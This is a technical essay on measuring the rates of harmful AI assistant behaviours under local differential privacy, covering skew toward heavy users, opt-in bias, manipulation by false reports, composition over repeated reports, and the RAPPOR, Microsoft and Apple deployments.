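*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Most used it on only a few days, but a long tail used it on many. Frequent users also had more conversations per day, with more programming and professional writing and less travel and shopping. These differences were present from the start, so heavy use does not seem to have caused them.

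Smaller groups can be just as lopsided. In the university courses described in *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 18 of the 214 students who used a chatbot wrote more than half of the messages. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the full chat histories of 36 undergraduates, who averaged 45 sessions each with a standard deviation of 66. If each student's sessions were all alike, an average over the roughly 1,600 sessions would be only as precise as an equally weighted average over

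36 / (1 + (66/45)²) = 11 students

because a few heavy users would dominate it.

Heavy users also encounter different behaviour. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode set off every classifier more often than randomly chosen voice users did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. The choice between counting users and counting conversations can then decide whether a monitor notices a problem at all. The following population is hypothetical:

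| Group | Share of users | Conversations per week | Share of them that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Regular users | 9% | 30 | 1% |
| Heavy users | 1% | 200 | 5% |

Now suppose that a new model version doubles the last figure to 10% and changes nothing else. If bad conversations occur independently within each group, three reasonable measures respond as follows:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
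|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one bad conversation | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average share of a user's conversations that are bad | 0.59% | 0.64% |
| Share of all conversations that are bad | 1.6% | 2.7% |

The weekly yes/no feature does not detect the change, because nearly every heavy user already had a bad conversation under the old version. The second measure moves by 0.05 points, half the standard error for a million reports at ε = 1.

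To estimate the third measure, each device counts its user's bad conversations, up to a cap of 30. It converts the count into a yes with probability count/30 and then applies randomised response. With a million users, the standard error is 30 × 0.96/1,000, or 0.029 bad conversations per user. Dividing by the average of 9.2 conversations per user, which a cloud provider knows, gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. With a million separate users on each version, the rise from 1.6% to 2.7% would be about 2.4 standard errors, so the monitor would probably detect it. A cap of 200 would cover every possible count, but the noise would be nearly seven times larger, too large for the monitor to detect the rise.

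The mix of users also changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the six months as individual users did, because people who joined later had different habits. If a monitor compared monthly averages, a wave of new users could easily look like a change in the model. The monitor could instead compare only people who joined in the same month, but each group would have fewer reports and therefore a larger standard error.

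### Who agrees to report

Volunteers can be unlike other users. Several of the studies above used WildChat for testing, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose creators offered free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this offer may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests.

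Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 22% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for similarly infrequent Copilot users. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the products, since many people used Copilot to look things up. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether classifier error rates measured on WildChat apply to ordinary users.

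Even a small difference between reporters and other users can cause more error than the privacy noise. Suppose that 20 million of an assistant's 100 million users opt in, and that a behaviour affects 2% of them and 3% of everyone else. The true rate is 2.8%. At ε = 1, the monitor would estimate about 2%, with a standard error of 0.022 points and a 95% interval from 1.96% to 2.04%. That estimate is 37 standard errors too low, and recruiting more people of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the two groups differed by 0.1 points, the error would still be nearly four standard errors.

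Reweighting can correct for differences that the monitor can observe. If light, regular and heavy users make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the population but 60%, 30% and 10% of the reporters, the monitor can weight their reports by 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1. This raises the standard error from the noise by only 17%. Each report then has to carry a label for the user's level of activity. A cloud provider already knows that level, but an outside monitor would learn something from the label, which would also make shuffling less protective.

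The correction works only if, within each group, the people who report resemble those who do not, so it cannot help if the behaviour affects who reports. For example, someone whose assistant has encouraged a delusion about surveillance may be especially unlikely to turn on data sharing. Strong privacy might persuade more people to take part, but even paid participants drop out. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a four-week trial that paid $100, and 981 finished it.

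### Events that reach many users at once

A viral prompt, a news story or an outage can change many users' conversations in the same week. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' answers, the variance of the true share among n users is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if users are uncorrelated, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if they have correlation ρ. For a behaviour with a 2% rate, a correlation of just 0.0001 gives a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, so the true rate would typically vary between about 1.9% and 2.1% from week to week.

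A million reports at ε = 1 have a standard error of 0.097 points. One week's figure then has a standard error of √(0.097² + 0.14²), or 0.17 points, as an estimate of the long-run rate, so the usual interval is too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. With 100 million reports, it is too narrow by a factor of 14. The mistake therefore matters most for the largest systems, which otherwise have the least noise. Only more weeks of data will reduce the error, and one week's reports aren't enough to estimate its size.

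A monitor should avoid comparing the week before a model update with the week after, because a prompt that goes viral in only one of those weeks can distort the comparison. If the provider instead gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users in the same week, a viral prompt reaches both groups, and most of its effect cancels out when the groups are compared.

### Accounts and people

A monitor counts accounts, devices or addresses, and their number can differ greatly from the number of people. WildChat identifies its users only by scrambled internet addresses and browser details. According to *WildChat* (2024), some addresses changed mid-conversation, so one person can look like several. Shared networks can make several people look like one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to more than one person. These were less than 0.2% of all the addresses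 but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, 21% of the total.

The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports a million conversations from up to 210,000 addresses, or nearly five each. Some of the difference may come from how people used the two services, but the filtering and the use of addresses make it hard to know.

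Shared accounts inflate the measured rate of a weekly yes/no feature. If 2% of people encounter a behaviour and three unrelated people share an account, the chance that the account records it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Automated accounts usually lower the rate. Later parts of WildChat contain huge spikes of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. If such accounts never showed the behaviour and their share of reports rose from 5% to 30%, the measured rate would fall from 1.9% to 1.4% while the rate among people stayed at 2%.

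Extra accounts also weaken privacy. If one person has three accounts and each sends a report at ε = 1, the person's total ε is 3, and together the reports can multiply the odds of a correct guess by 20.

### Many conversations from each user

A user with 100 conversations knows more about an assistant than a user with one, and it would be wasteful to ignore this. Kent, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, work out how much it can help when ε covers everything a user contributes. In their main model, each of n users holds T records, and every record of every user is an independent draw from the same distribution. For d yes/no features and ε up to 1, the best possible total squared error is of order

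d²/(nTε²) + e^(−cnε²/d)

for some constant c, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the earlier bound with nT in place of n. Up to a point, 10,000 users with 100 conversations each are therefore as good as a million users with one each, and each user's whole history shares a single ε.

The second term does not contain T. Even if every user knew all d rates exactly, their noised reports could carry only about nε² nats of information. Specifying d rates to within a distance Δ takes about d × log(1/Δ) nats, so Δ cannot fall much below e^(−nε²/d). This floor shrinks exponentially as users join, but the theorem requires n to exceed a constant times d log(d)/ε². With too few users, no amount of data per user will help. For 100 features at ε = 1, the constants in the proof for unlimited records require about 38,000 users. In the simulations, which estimated a single mean with 100 or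 200 users, the floor was visible at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 4, even with ten million records per user.

Their method for one feature shows where the gain comes from:

1. Half of the users' devices calculate their own average and send a noised vote for the narrow interval that contains it.
2. The collector picks the interval with the most votes and widens it slightly.
3. The other devices move their averages to the edge of this interval if they lie outside it, add Laplace noise in proportion to its width, and report.

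Suppose 10,000 users each have 100 conversations, and every conversation has a 2% chance of being bad. Nearly every user's share of bad conversations then falls between 0% and 10%. At ε = 1, Laplace noise wide enough for the full range from 0% to 100% would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, even if every user reported. Noise scaled to the narrower range would reduce the standard error to 0.20 points, even with only half of the users reporting in the final step.

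The gain depends on users being alike. If 99% of users have a bad-conversation rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 60%, the true average is about 1.6%. The method would cut the second group's averages to 10% and report about 1.1%, with no indication that it had removed most of the evidence about the worst-affected people. The heavy voice-mode users that Phang and colleagues studied were similarly uneven.

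Moderate differences between users may do less harm. Kent and colleagues tested the method on Texas police records, treating 822 officers as the users and 300 traffic stops by each officer as that user's data. They shuffled each officer's stops to reduce dependence over time. In estimating the share of stops that led to a search, the method beat both simpler private methods at ε = 1 and above, even though officers presumably search at different rates.

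They also study users of m different types, each with its own average. The floor then becomes e^(−cnε²/m²), which is worse because each type has only some of the users. The types must have clearly different averages, and no type may be much smaller than 1/m of the population. A 1% minority of badly affected users would probably fall outside the theorem unless the monitor allowed for dozens of types.

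For central noise, Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, let every user have a different rate and a different number of records. If the rates have mean p and variance σ², the average of one user's k yes/no records has variance

p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)σ²

More records from one user shrink the first term but not the second, because one person's habits are limited evidence about other people's. With p = 2% and a standard deviation of 5 points between users, the variance of a user's average is 0.0196 with one conversation and 0.0026 with 200. A user with 200 conversations therefore provides only about as much information as eight users with one conversation each. Cummings and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an estimator with central noise can weight users accordingly and lose almost no accuracy from the privacy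 protection.

Their result assumes that a user's rate is unrelated to the amount of data, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. The evidence above contradicts this assumption for AI assistants, and such weights would tilt the estimate towards heavy users. A monitor also has little reason to use them when local noise is set at ε = 1. If each device reports its average by randomised response, the variance of the corrected report is between 0.92 and 0.94 for every user in this example, however many conversations they had. Equal weights therefore lose almost no precision, and they keep the estimate an average over people.

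### Users who choose different privacy levels

Some users may want stronger privacy than others. For this case, Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the sum of the squared ε_i, so users with a low ε add little accuracy. To reach the bound, the collector gives noisier reports less weight. Suppose 900,000 users choose ε = 0.25 and 100,000 choose ε = 1. The variance of a corrected report is 15.9 in the first group and 0.92 in the second. Equal weights give a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. The best weights lower it to 0.25 points and give the smaller group 66% of the total weight.

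Aliakbarpour and colleagues assume that users' privacy choices are unrelated to their data, but people with more sensitive conversations may well choose more protection. If the behaviour affects 3% of the stricter group and 1% of the less strict group, the true rate is 2.8%, but the weighted estimate would centre on 1.7%, which is more than four standard errors too low. The monitor should instead weight the two groups by their number of users and accept the larger standard error, at least until it has checked whether their rates differ.

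Such choices affect accuracy differently when noise is added centrally. Dong and Ge (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, describe a saturation effect from earlier research: once the strictest users determine the noise, relaxing everyone else's privacy may not improve accuracy. With local noise, every user who raises ε towards 1 adds to the sum. Dong and Ge also study a stricter guarantee under which the privacy settings themselves are secret. Anyone monitoring with local noise should consider this too, because ε limits only what a report reveals, and choosing the strictest setting is itself a clue if mostly people with something to hide choose it.

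### False reports

All the results above assume that everyone's software follows the rules. Some reporters may not, perhaps because they dislike a new model or want a competitor to look bad. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove how much damage they can do. People who lie about their true answers but otherwise follow the protocol can shift a rate by at most their share of the reporters, m/n, with or without privacy. If they also control what their devices send, they can shift it by an amount of order

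(m/n) / ε

in addition to the ordinary noise. The proof covers every method of local differential privacy in which each user reports once and questions do not depend on earlier answers, so a cleverer estimator cannot remove the problem.

The factor 1/ε comes from the correction. A private report is only weakly related to the true answer, so the collector has to magnify small differences in the reports, including those caused by false reports. With randomised response, one report can move the estimate up to (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) times as much as one true answer could. This ratio is 8.0 at ε = 0.25, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 1.04 at ε = 4, so weaker privacy makes the estimate more robust in this respect.

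The effect of the number of features, d, depends on the kind of question. The next table gives the orders of magnitude for small ε, apart from constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors:

| Quantity estimated | Error from the noise | Extra error from m dishonest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no rate | 1/(ε√n) | (m/n)/ε |
| d yes/no rates, largest single error | √(d log d)/(ε√n) | (m/n)/ε |
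| Shares of d exclusive answers, all errors added up | d/(ε√n) | (m/n) × √d/ε |

For separate yes/no features, the best methods keep the extra error independent of d. This holds only if dishonest reporters cannot exploit the random assignment of questions, so the collector should assign the questions itself and reject answers to any others. For exclusive answers to one question, the total distortion grows with √d. The estimates become worthless once the dishonest share reaches about ε/√d, which at ε = 1 is 10% for 100 answers and 1% for 10,000, ignoring constants. Cheu, Smith and Ullman show that a popular method, in which each user sends a noised bit for every possible answer, allows about √d times more distortion than necessary.

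Dishonest reports again distort estimates of rare behaviours the most, relative to the true rate. If 0.1% of reporters are dishonest, they can shift a yes/no rate by up to 0.22 percentage points at ε = 1, which is more than a true rate of 0.15%. Adding honest users reduces this error only if the dishonest share falls. The collector also can't simply discard suspicious reports, because local privacy requires that any report could have come from any honest user.

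Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend checking that devices run the correct randomising software, or using cryptographic methods that imitate central noise. With Prio's checks, for example, a dishonest user can change a count by only one. Neither measure stops someone from opening thousands of accounts and lying in each, so a monitor also needs to limit how many reports one person can send.

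## Collecting from the same users again and again

Unlike a one-time survey, weekly monitoring collects repeated reports from the same users, and each report reveals a little more about its sender. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of the reports add up, so someone who sends 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 has a total ε of 52 for the year. According to *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017), T reports at ε each can together be up to e^(Tε) times as likely under one user history as under another.

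This loss is real for the worst-affected users. Suppose an assistant encourages someone's false beliefs every week for a year, and the software applies fresh randomised response each time. A collector who can link the reports should see about 38 yeses and 14 noes. Each yes in excess of the noes multiplies the odds that the behaviour happened every week rather than never by e, so an excess of 24 multiplies them by about 26 billion. A user who met the behaviour in only one week is much safer. Their true answers differ from an unaffected user's in only that week, so the reports can multiply the odds that they were affected by at most 2.7.

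A second rule, advanced composition, gives a smaller total in some cases, in return for a small probability δ of exceeding it. For k reports at ε each, one version of the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

When ε is small, the first term dominates and the total grows with √k instead of k. At ε = 1, k = 52 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 68, which is worse than the 52 from simply adding the ε values. The rule helps when there are many reports that each reveal very little.

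### A yearly budget of 1

Suppose a monitor wants weekly figures but promises each user a total ε of 1 for the year. If all users report every week, each report gets ε = 1/52. The variance of a corrected report, e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², then rises about 2,900-fold, from 0.92 at ε = 1 to about 2,700 at ε = 1/52. Advanced composition would allow a weekly ε of 0.0225 instead of 0.0192, which reduces the standard error by only 15%.

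It is much better for each user's software to pick one week of the year at random and spend the whole budget then. With 800 million users, about 15.4 million report each week, and the standard error for a rare behaviour is

0.96/√15,400,000 = 0.00024, or 0.024 percentage points

That is 16% of the 0.15% rate that OpenAI reported for signs of suicidal planning. The variance is only 52 times what it would be if everyone reported weekly at ε = 1. With ten features, each user answers one question in one week, and the standard error grows by a factor of √10.

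| Arrangement, 800 million users | Total ε per year | Standard error, one feature | Standard error, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports weekly at ε = 1 | 52 | 0.003 points (2% of the rate) | 0.011 points (7%) |
| Everyone reports weekly at ε = 1/52 | 1 | 0.18 points (123%) | 0.58 points (388%) |
| Everyone reports in one random week at ε = 1 | 1 | 0.024 points (16%) | 0.077 points (52%) |

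With ten features, a single week's figure for a 0.15% behaviour is therefore close to useless, and the monitor has to pool several weeks of reports. Detecting a halving of the rate between two model versions takes about 51 million reports per feature, as calculated earlier. At 15.4 million reports a week, both versions would have to run side by side for just over three weeks with one feature, or 33 weeks with ten. Detecting a fall of one fifth across ten features would take four years, and the provider would probably have retired both versions by then.

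Privacy loss adds up under the same rules in central differential privacy, but the noise can stay small relative to the counts. Splitting a yearly ε of 1 over 52 weekly counts gives each count Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 74 people, while a 0.15% rate among 800 million users is 1.2 million people.

### RAPPOR's remembered answers

If a user's true answer stays the same, the software can reuse the noise as well, so that the collector has nothing to average out. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, built Google's system for Chrome around this idea. To report a homepage, for instance, the browser does the following:

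1. It uses h hash functions to mark up to h positions in a row of bits, which represents the address.
2. It adds permanent noise. Each bit keeps its true value with probability 1 − f and otherwise becomes 0 or 1 at random. The browser stores the result and reuses it whenever it reports that address.
3. It adds one-time noise. For each report, it sends a 1 with probability q where the stored bit is 1, and with a lower probability p where the stored bit is 0.

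Someone who collects reports forever can learn the stored row but not the true one behind it. The permanent noise limits the total ε for one unchanging value to

2h × ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2))

For homepages, Google used h = 2 and f = 0.75, which gives a lifetime ε of 2.04, compared with 0.53 for a single report. The one-time noise added to each report also stops the stored row from serving as an identifier for tracking a browser. About 14 million browsers reported daily, and the analysis could detect a homepage only if more than about 14,000 of them shared it. It found 31 unexpected homepages, some of which may have been set by malicious software.

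For a yes/no behaviour, a device that applies permanent noise at ε = 1 stores the true answer with probability 0.731. If the device then sends the stored answer with probability 0.75 and its opposite otherwise, the report matches the true answer with probability 0.616. This second step makes reports harder to link, but it raises the standard error from 0.96/√n to about 2.1/√n.

With remembered noise, if most users' answers never change, averaging 52 weekly figures is hardly more accurate than using one, because the errors repeat. But changes from week to week become much easier to measure, because the noise cancels for every user whose answer stayed the same. With a million users, of whom 4% change their answer between two weeks, permanent noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.027 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for fresh noise.

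Reusing stored answers can reveal when a user's true answer changes. A device stores one randomised answer for "yes" and another for "no", and at ε = 1 these differ with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 61%. If a user meets a rare behaviour in one week of the year, then without the one-time noise, a collector who links the reports has a 61% chance of seeing 51 identical answers and one different one. Because the behaviour is rare, the week with the different answer is almost certainly the week it occurred. Fresh randomised response each week would have protected this user far better.

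Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova warn that the lifetime guarantee assumes a value that does not change, and weakens when a user's successive values are related. In their extreme example, a user's age in days is reported every day, so each value is new and the stored answers together reveal the age. They also note that one person may have several devices, each with its own stored noise. An assistant's users often switch between a phone and a laptop, so the stored answer would have to be tied to the account, not the device.

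Related questions cause the same problem as related values. *Differential privacy, part 3*, by the digital rights group Access Now, identifies 135 measurements in Chrome's public code that used RAPPOR. Each had its own permanent privacy budget, 4.39 for 107 of them and 7.78 for the other 28. These budgets add up to 688 if each measurement collects one value. One measurement recorded that a site had shown a banner and another that the user had dismissed it, so dismissing a banner reported the same visit twice. A monitor with separate questions about flattery and encouraging delusions could easily have the same problem. Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR, which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines marks as deprecated in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

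### Microsoft's one-bit reports

RAPPOR suits homepages, which rarely change, but not the number of seconds someone spends in an app, which is slightly different every day. Ding and colleagues solved this for Windows by rounding the numbers before remembering anything. With m as the largest possible value, the coarsest version works like this:

1. At setup, the device picks a random threshold between 0 and m and keeps it. It rounds every value above the threshold up to m and every other value down to 0.
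2. It draws one random bit for 0 and one for m, and stores both. At ε = 1, the bit for m is 1 with probability 0.731, and the bit for 0 is 1 with probability 0.269.
3. At each collection, it sends the stored bit for the current rounded value, after flipping it with a small probability γ.

Someone who uses an app for a quarter of the maximum time has a one in four chance of drawing a threshold that rounds their usage up to m. Over many users the rounding errors cancel, and Ding and colleagues prove that rounding doesn't reduce accuracy in a single round of collection. With three million users and ε = 1, their error bound puts the estimate of average daily use within about two and a half minutes of the true value, with 95% confidence. The extra flips, with γ = 0.2, widen this to about four minutes.

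Microsoft deployed the method on millions of devices, starting with members of its Windows Insider testing programme. It collected app usage every six hours at ε = 1, with γ = 0.2. The paper gives ε as 0.686 for one app in one round after the flips, and 1.672 for any number of apps together, because the time spent in all of them cannot exceed six hours. The paper's formula gives lower values with these settings, 0.57 for one app and hence 1.34 for all apps, so the published figures are conservative.

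Over many rounds, the guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy. It applies only between users with the same "behaviour pattern", whose rounded values change on the same days. If a pattern includes w different rounded values, any set of stored bits is at most e^(wε) times as likely to come from one such user as from another. An observer may be able to see the pattern itself. In a month of data from three million users, more than two million kept a single rounded value all month for each of two apps, but between 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other person shared. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, object that people with unusual habits may get no protection from this kind of guarantee.

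The flips in step 3 add false changes, which hide when a real change happened. At γ = 0.2, a user who sends 52 weekly reports has about ten flipped answers a year, and one real change is hard to pick out among them. The calculation below compares this protection with that of fresh randomised response at ε = 1, for a rare yes/no behaviour. It assumes that the user's stored bit for "no" is 0, and that the collector has worked this out from the other weeks.

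| Weeks in which the user met the behaviour | Most that the reports can multiply the odds, remembered bits with flips | The same, fresh noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 47 | 20 |

Remembering answers is therefore poorly suited to behaviours that most users rarely or never encounter. It mainly helps people whose answer is yes nearly every week, because their reports reveal little beyond their one stored bit, no matter how many they send.

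### Apple's daily allowance

Apple chose to limit the number of reports instead. Its devices have an allowance for each kind of data, but the allowance refills. Apple had not published its settings in 2017, when *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* showed how this worked. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software, changed its configuration files and watched what it sent.

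Each record had an ε of only 1 or 2, but a device could send several every day. The daily limit was two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search record at ε = 1 each. That adds up to 16 a day, or 5,840 a year. The Mac did not yet collect the links, so its total was 6 a day. An iPhone on iOS 10.1.1 reached 14, and a test version of iOS 11 added at least 29 more. Unused allowance also carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages would send ten records that day and ten the next.

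Apple disputed the findings. According to Wired, it objected that the researchers had added up the ε values for different kinds of data as if the data could be combined. Apple said it did not combine the data, built no profiles of individuals, and discarded identifiers such as internet addresses. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold however the collector behaves, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing.

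Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired the example of someone with a one-in-a-million medical condition whose phone reported it daily at ε = 14. One report could raise the probability that the person had the condition to about 50%, and a second would make it nearly certain. But 14 was the daily total for several kinds of data. Apple allowed two health records a week at ε = 1 each, so they would have taken seven weeks to reach 14. Apple was right that the daily total overstates what any one kind of data reveals, but because the allowance refills, repeated reports would eventually reveal just as much.

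Apple has since published its settings, and they are not stricter. In its overview, the daily totals range from 2 for types of health data to 8 for uses such as word suggestions and autoplay, and add up to 38. Desfontaines's list puts word suggestions and autoplay at 16 a day each, which would raise the sum to 54. Apple keeps the reports for up to 18 months.

Access Now judged Apple's system strong in practice because Apple strips identifiers from the reports, but found that the privacy loss measured by ε has no limit in the long run. It preferred Apple's shared allowance for related data to Google's separate allowances. Stripping identifiers takes more work for an AI assistant, since people usually sign in, and a provider that received weekly reports through their accounts could link all of a person's reports. A yearly budget of 1 that renews every January also has no long-run limit, though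 the total grows more slowly, reaching 10 after ten years.

### Asking only when the population has changed

Most weekly figures will be about the same as the week before, so a monitor could try to spend privacy only when there is something new to measure. The method of Joseph and colleagues does this:

1. Each device averages its own data over a period, such as the share of the week's conversations that were bad, and compares this with its average at the last update.
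2. It sends a noised vote on whether the published figure needs updating. Devices that see a large difference may vote yes in any period, and devices that see a small one only in some periods.
3. If enough votes are yes, all devices send a noised average and the collector publishes a new figure. Otherwise the old figure stands, and devices send random bits that reveal nothing.

Each device also has a cap on how many informative votes and averages it may send, and after that it answers at random. The total privacy loss therefore never exceeds ε, whatever the data. How much of the budget is used depends on how often the population changes, not on the number of weeks. For 800 million similar users at ε = 1, the accuracy theorem holds for up to about 200 changes, so even a rate that changed every week for a year would not exhaust the budget.

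If each user has ℓ conversations a week, the error over 52 weeks is proven to be at most about 108/√ℓ, with a 5% chance that this bound fails. With 20 conversations a week the bound is 24, which is uninformative because the rate must lie between 0 and 1. Even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of α requires about 1/α² conversations per user per week. That is 10,000 for an error of one percentage point, and 44 million for an error of one tenth of a 0.15% rate.

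Each device has to determine from its own data whether the whole population has changed, but 20 conversations are too few to show whether a rate has doubled from 0.15% to 0.3%. The method suits data that a device produces by the thousand, such as keystrokes or sensor readings. It also assumes that users belong to a limited number of groups and that everyone in a group has the same underlying rate, an assumption that heavy users of AI assistants would probably violate.

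### Asking about each user's own changes

Later work relies on individuals changing rarely instead. In the same 2018 paper as their theorem on shuffling, Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues gave a method whose error grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of periods, provided that each user's answer changes at most k times. A simplified version for 52 weekly yes/no answers, all starting at no, goes as follows:

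1. The device picks at random which of its first k changes it will report, for example the second.
2. It also picks a block length of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks. At the end of each block it sends a plus or a minus. If the chosen change fell in that block, it sends the true direction with probability 0.731. Otherwise it picks the sign at random.
3. The collector estimates the net change in each block and adds up the blocks so far. Week 37, for instance, needs one block of 32 weeks, one of four and one of one.

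Only one of each user's reports carries information, so the total ε for the year is 1. Calculating any week's figure takes at most five blocks, so the error grows slowly with time.

A calculation for this version gives a typical standard error of 8.8k/√n. A single bad week takes two changes, from no to yes and back, so k must be at least 2. With 800 million users, the standard error is then 0.06 percentage points, two and a half times what it would be if each user reported in one random week. The block method would become more accurate than random weeks only after about 1,000 periods, or nearly three years of daily figures, and only if no user had more than one bad spell in that time.

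Whether conversations change rarely enough depends on how common the behaviour is. Ding and colleagues' app data suggest that many people's habits are steady, but time spent in an app is a different kind of quantity from what an assistant said. If each week were independent, the average number of changes per user per year would be

51 × 2p(1 − p)

for a weekly rate p. This is 0.15 for a behaviour with a 0.15% rate, 2 at 2% and 16 at 20%. Real users who meet a behaviour one week are probably more likely to meet it the next, which would lower these numbers. The rarest behaviours therefore pass the test easily, but they are the ones that local noise hides most. Common behaviours, which a monitor can measure, change too often for the method to help. The average also conceals the people who matter most, since someone with five separate bad weeks has ten changes, and a cap of two would discard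 four of the five.

A monitor can avoid this problem by offering a weaker guarantee, which limits the total ε over any w consecutive periods but not over the long run. If the window is four weeks and a quarter of 800 million users report each week in rotation, the standard error is 0.007 percentage points, or about 5% of a 0.15% rate. Each user then sends 13 reports a year, for a total ε of 13. *PLDP-IDS* (2026) extends the approach by letting users differ in both ε and window length, and proposes two methods for estimating frequencies continuously, with an improved variant of each. Cautious users could then choose a window of a year while others chose a week. But users with long windows would report less often or with more noise, so weighting the reports for accuracy could bias the estimate, as it can when users choose their own ε.
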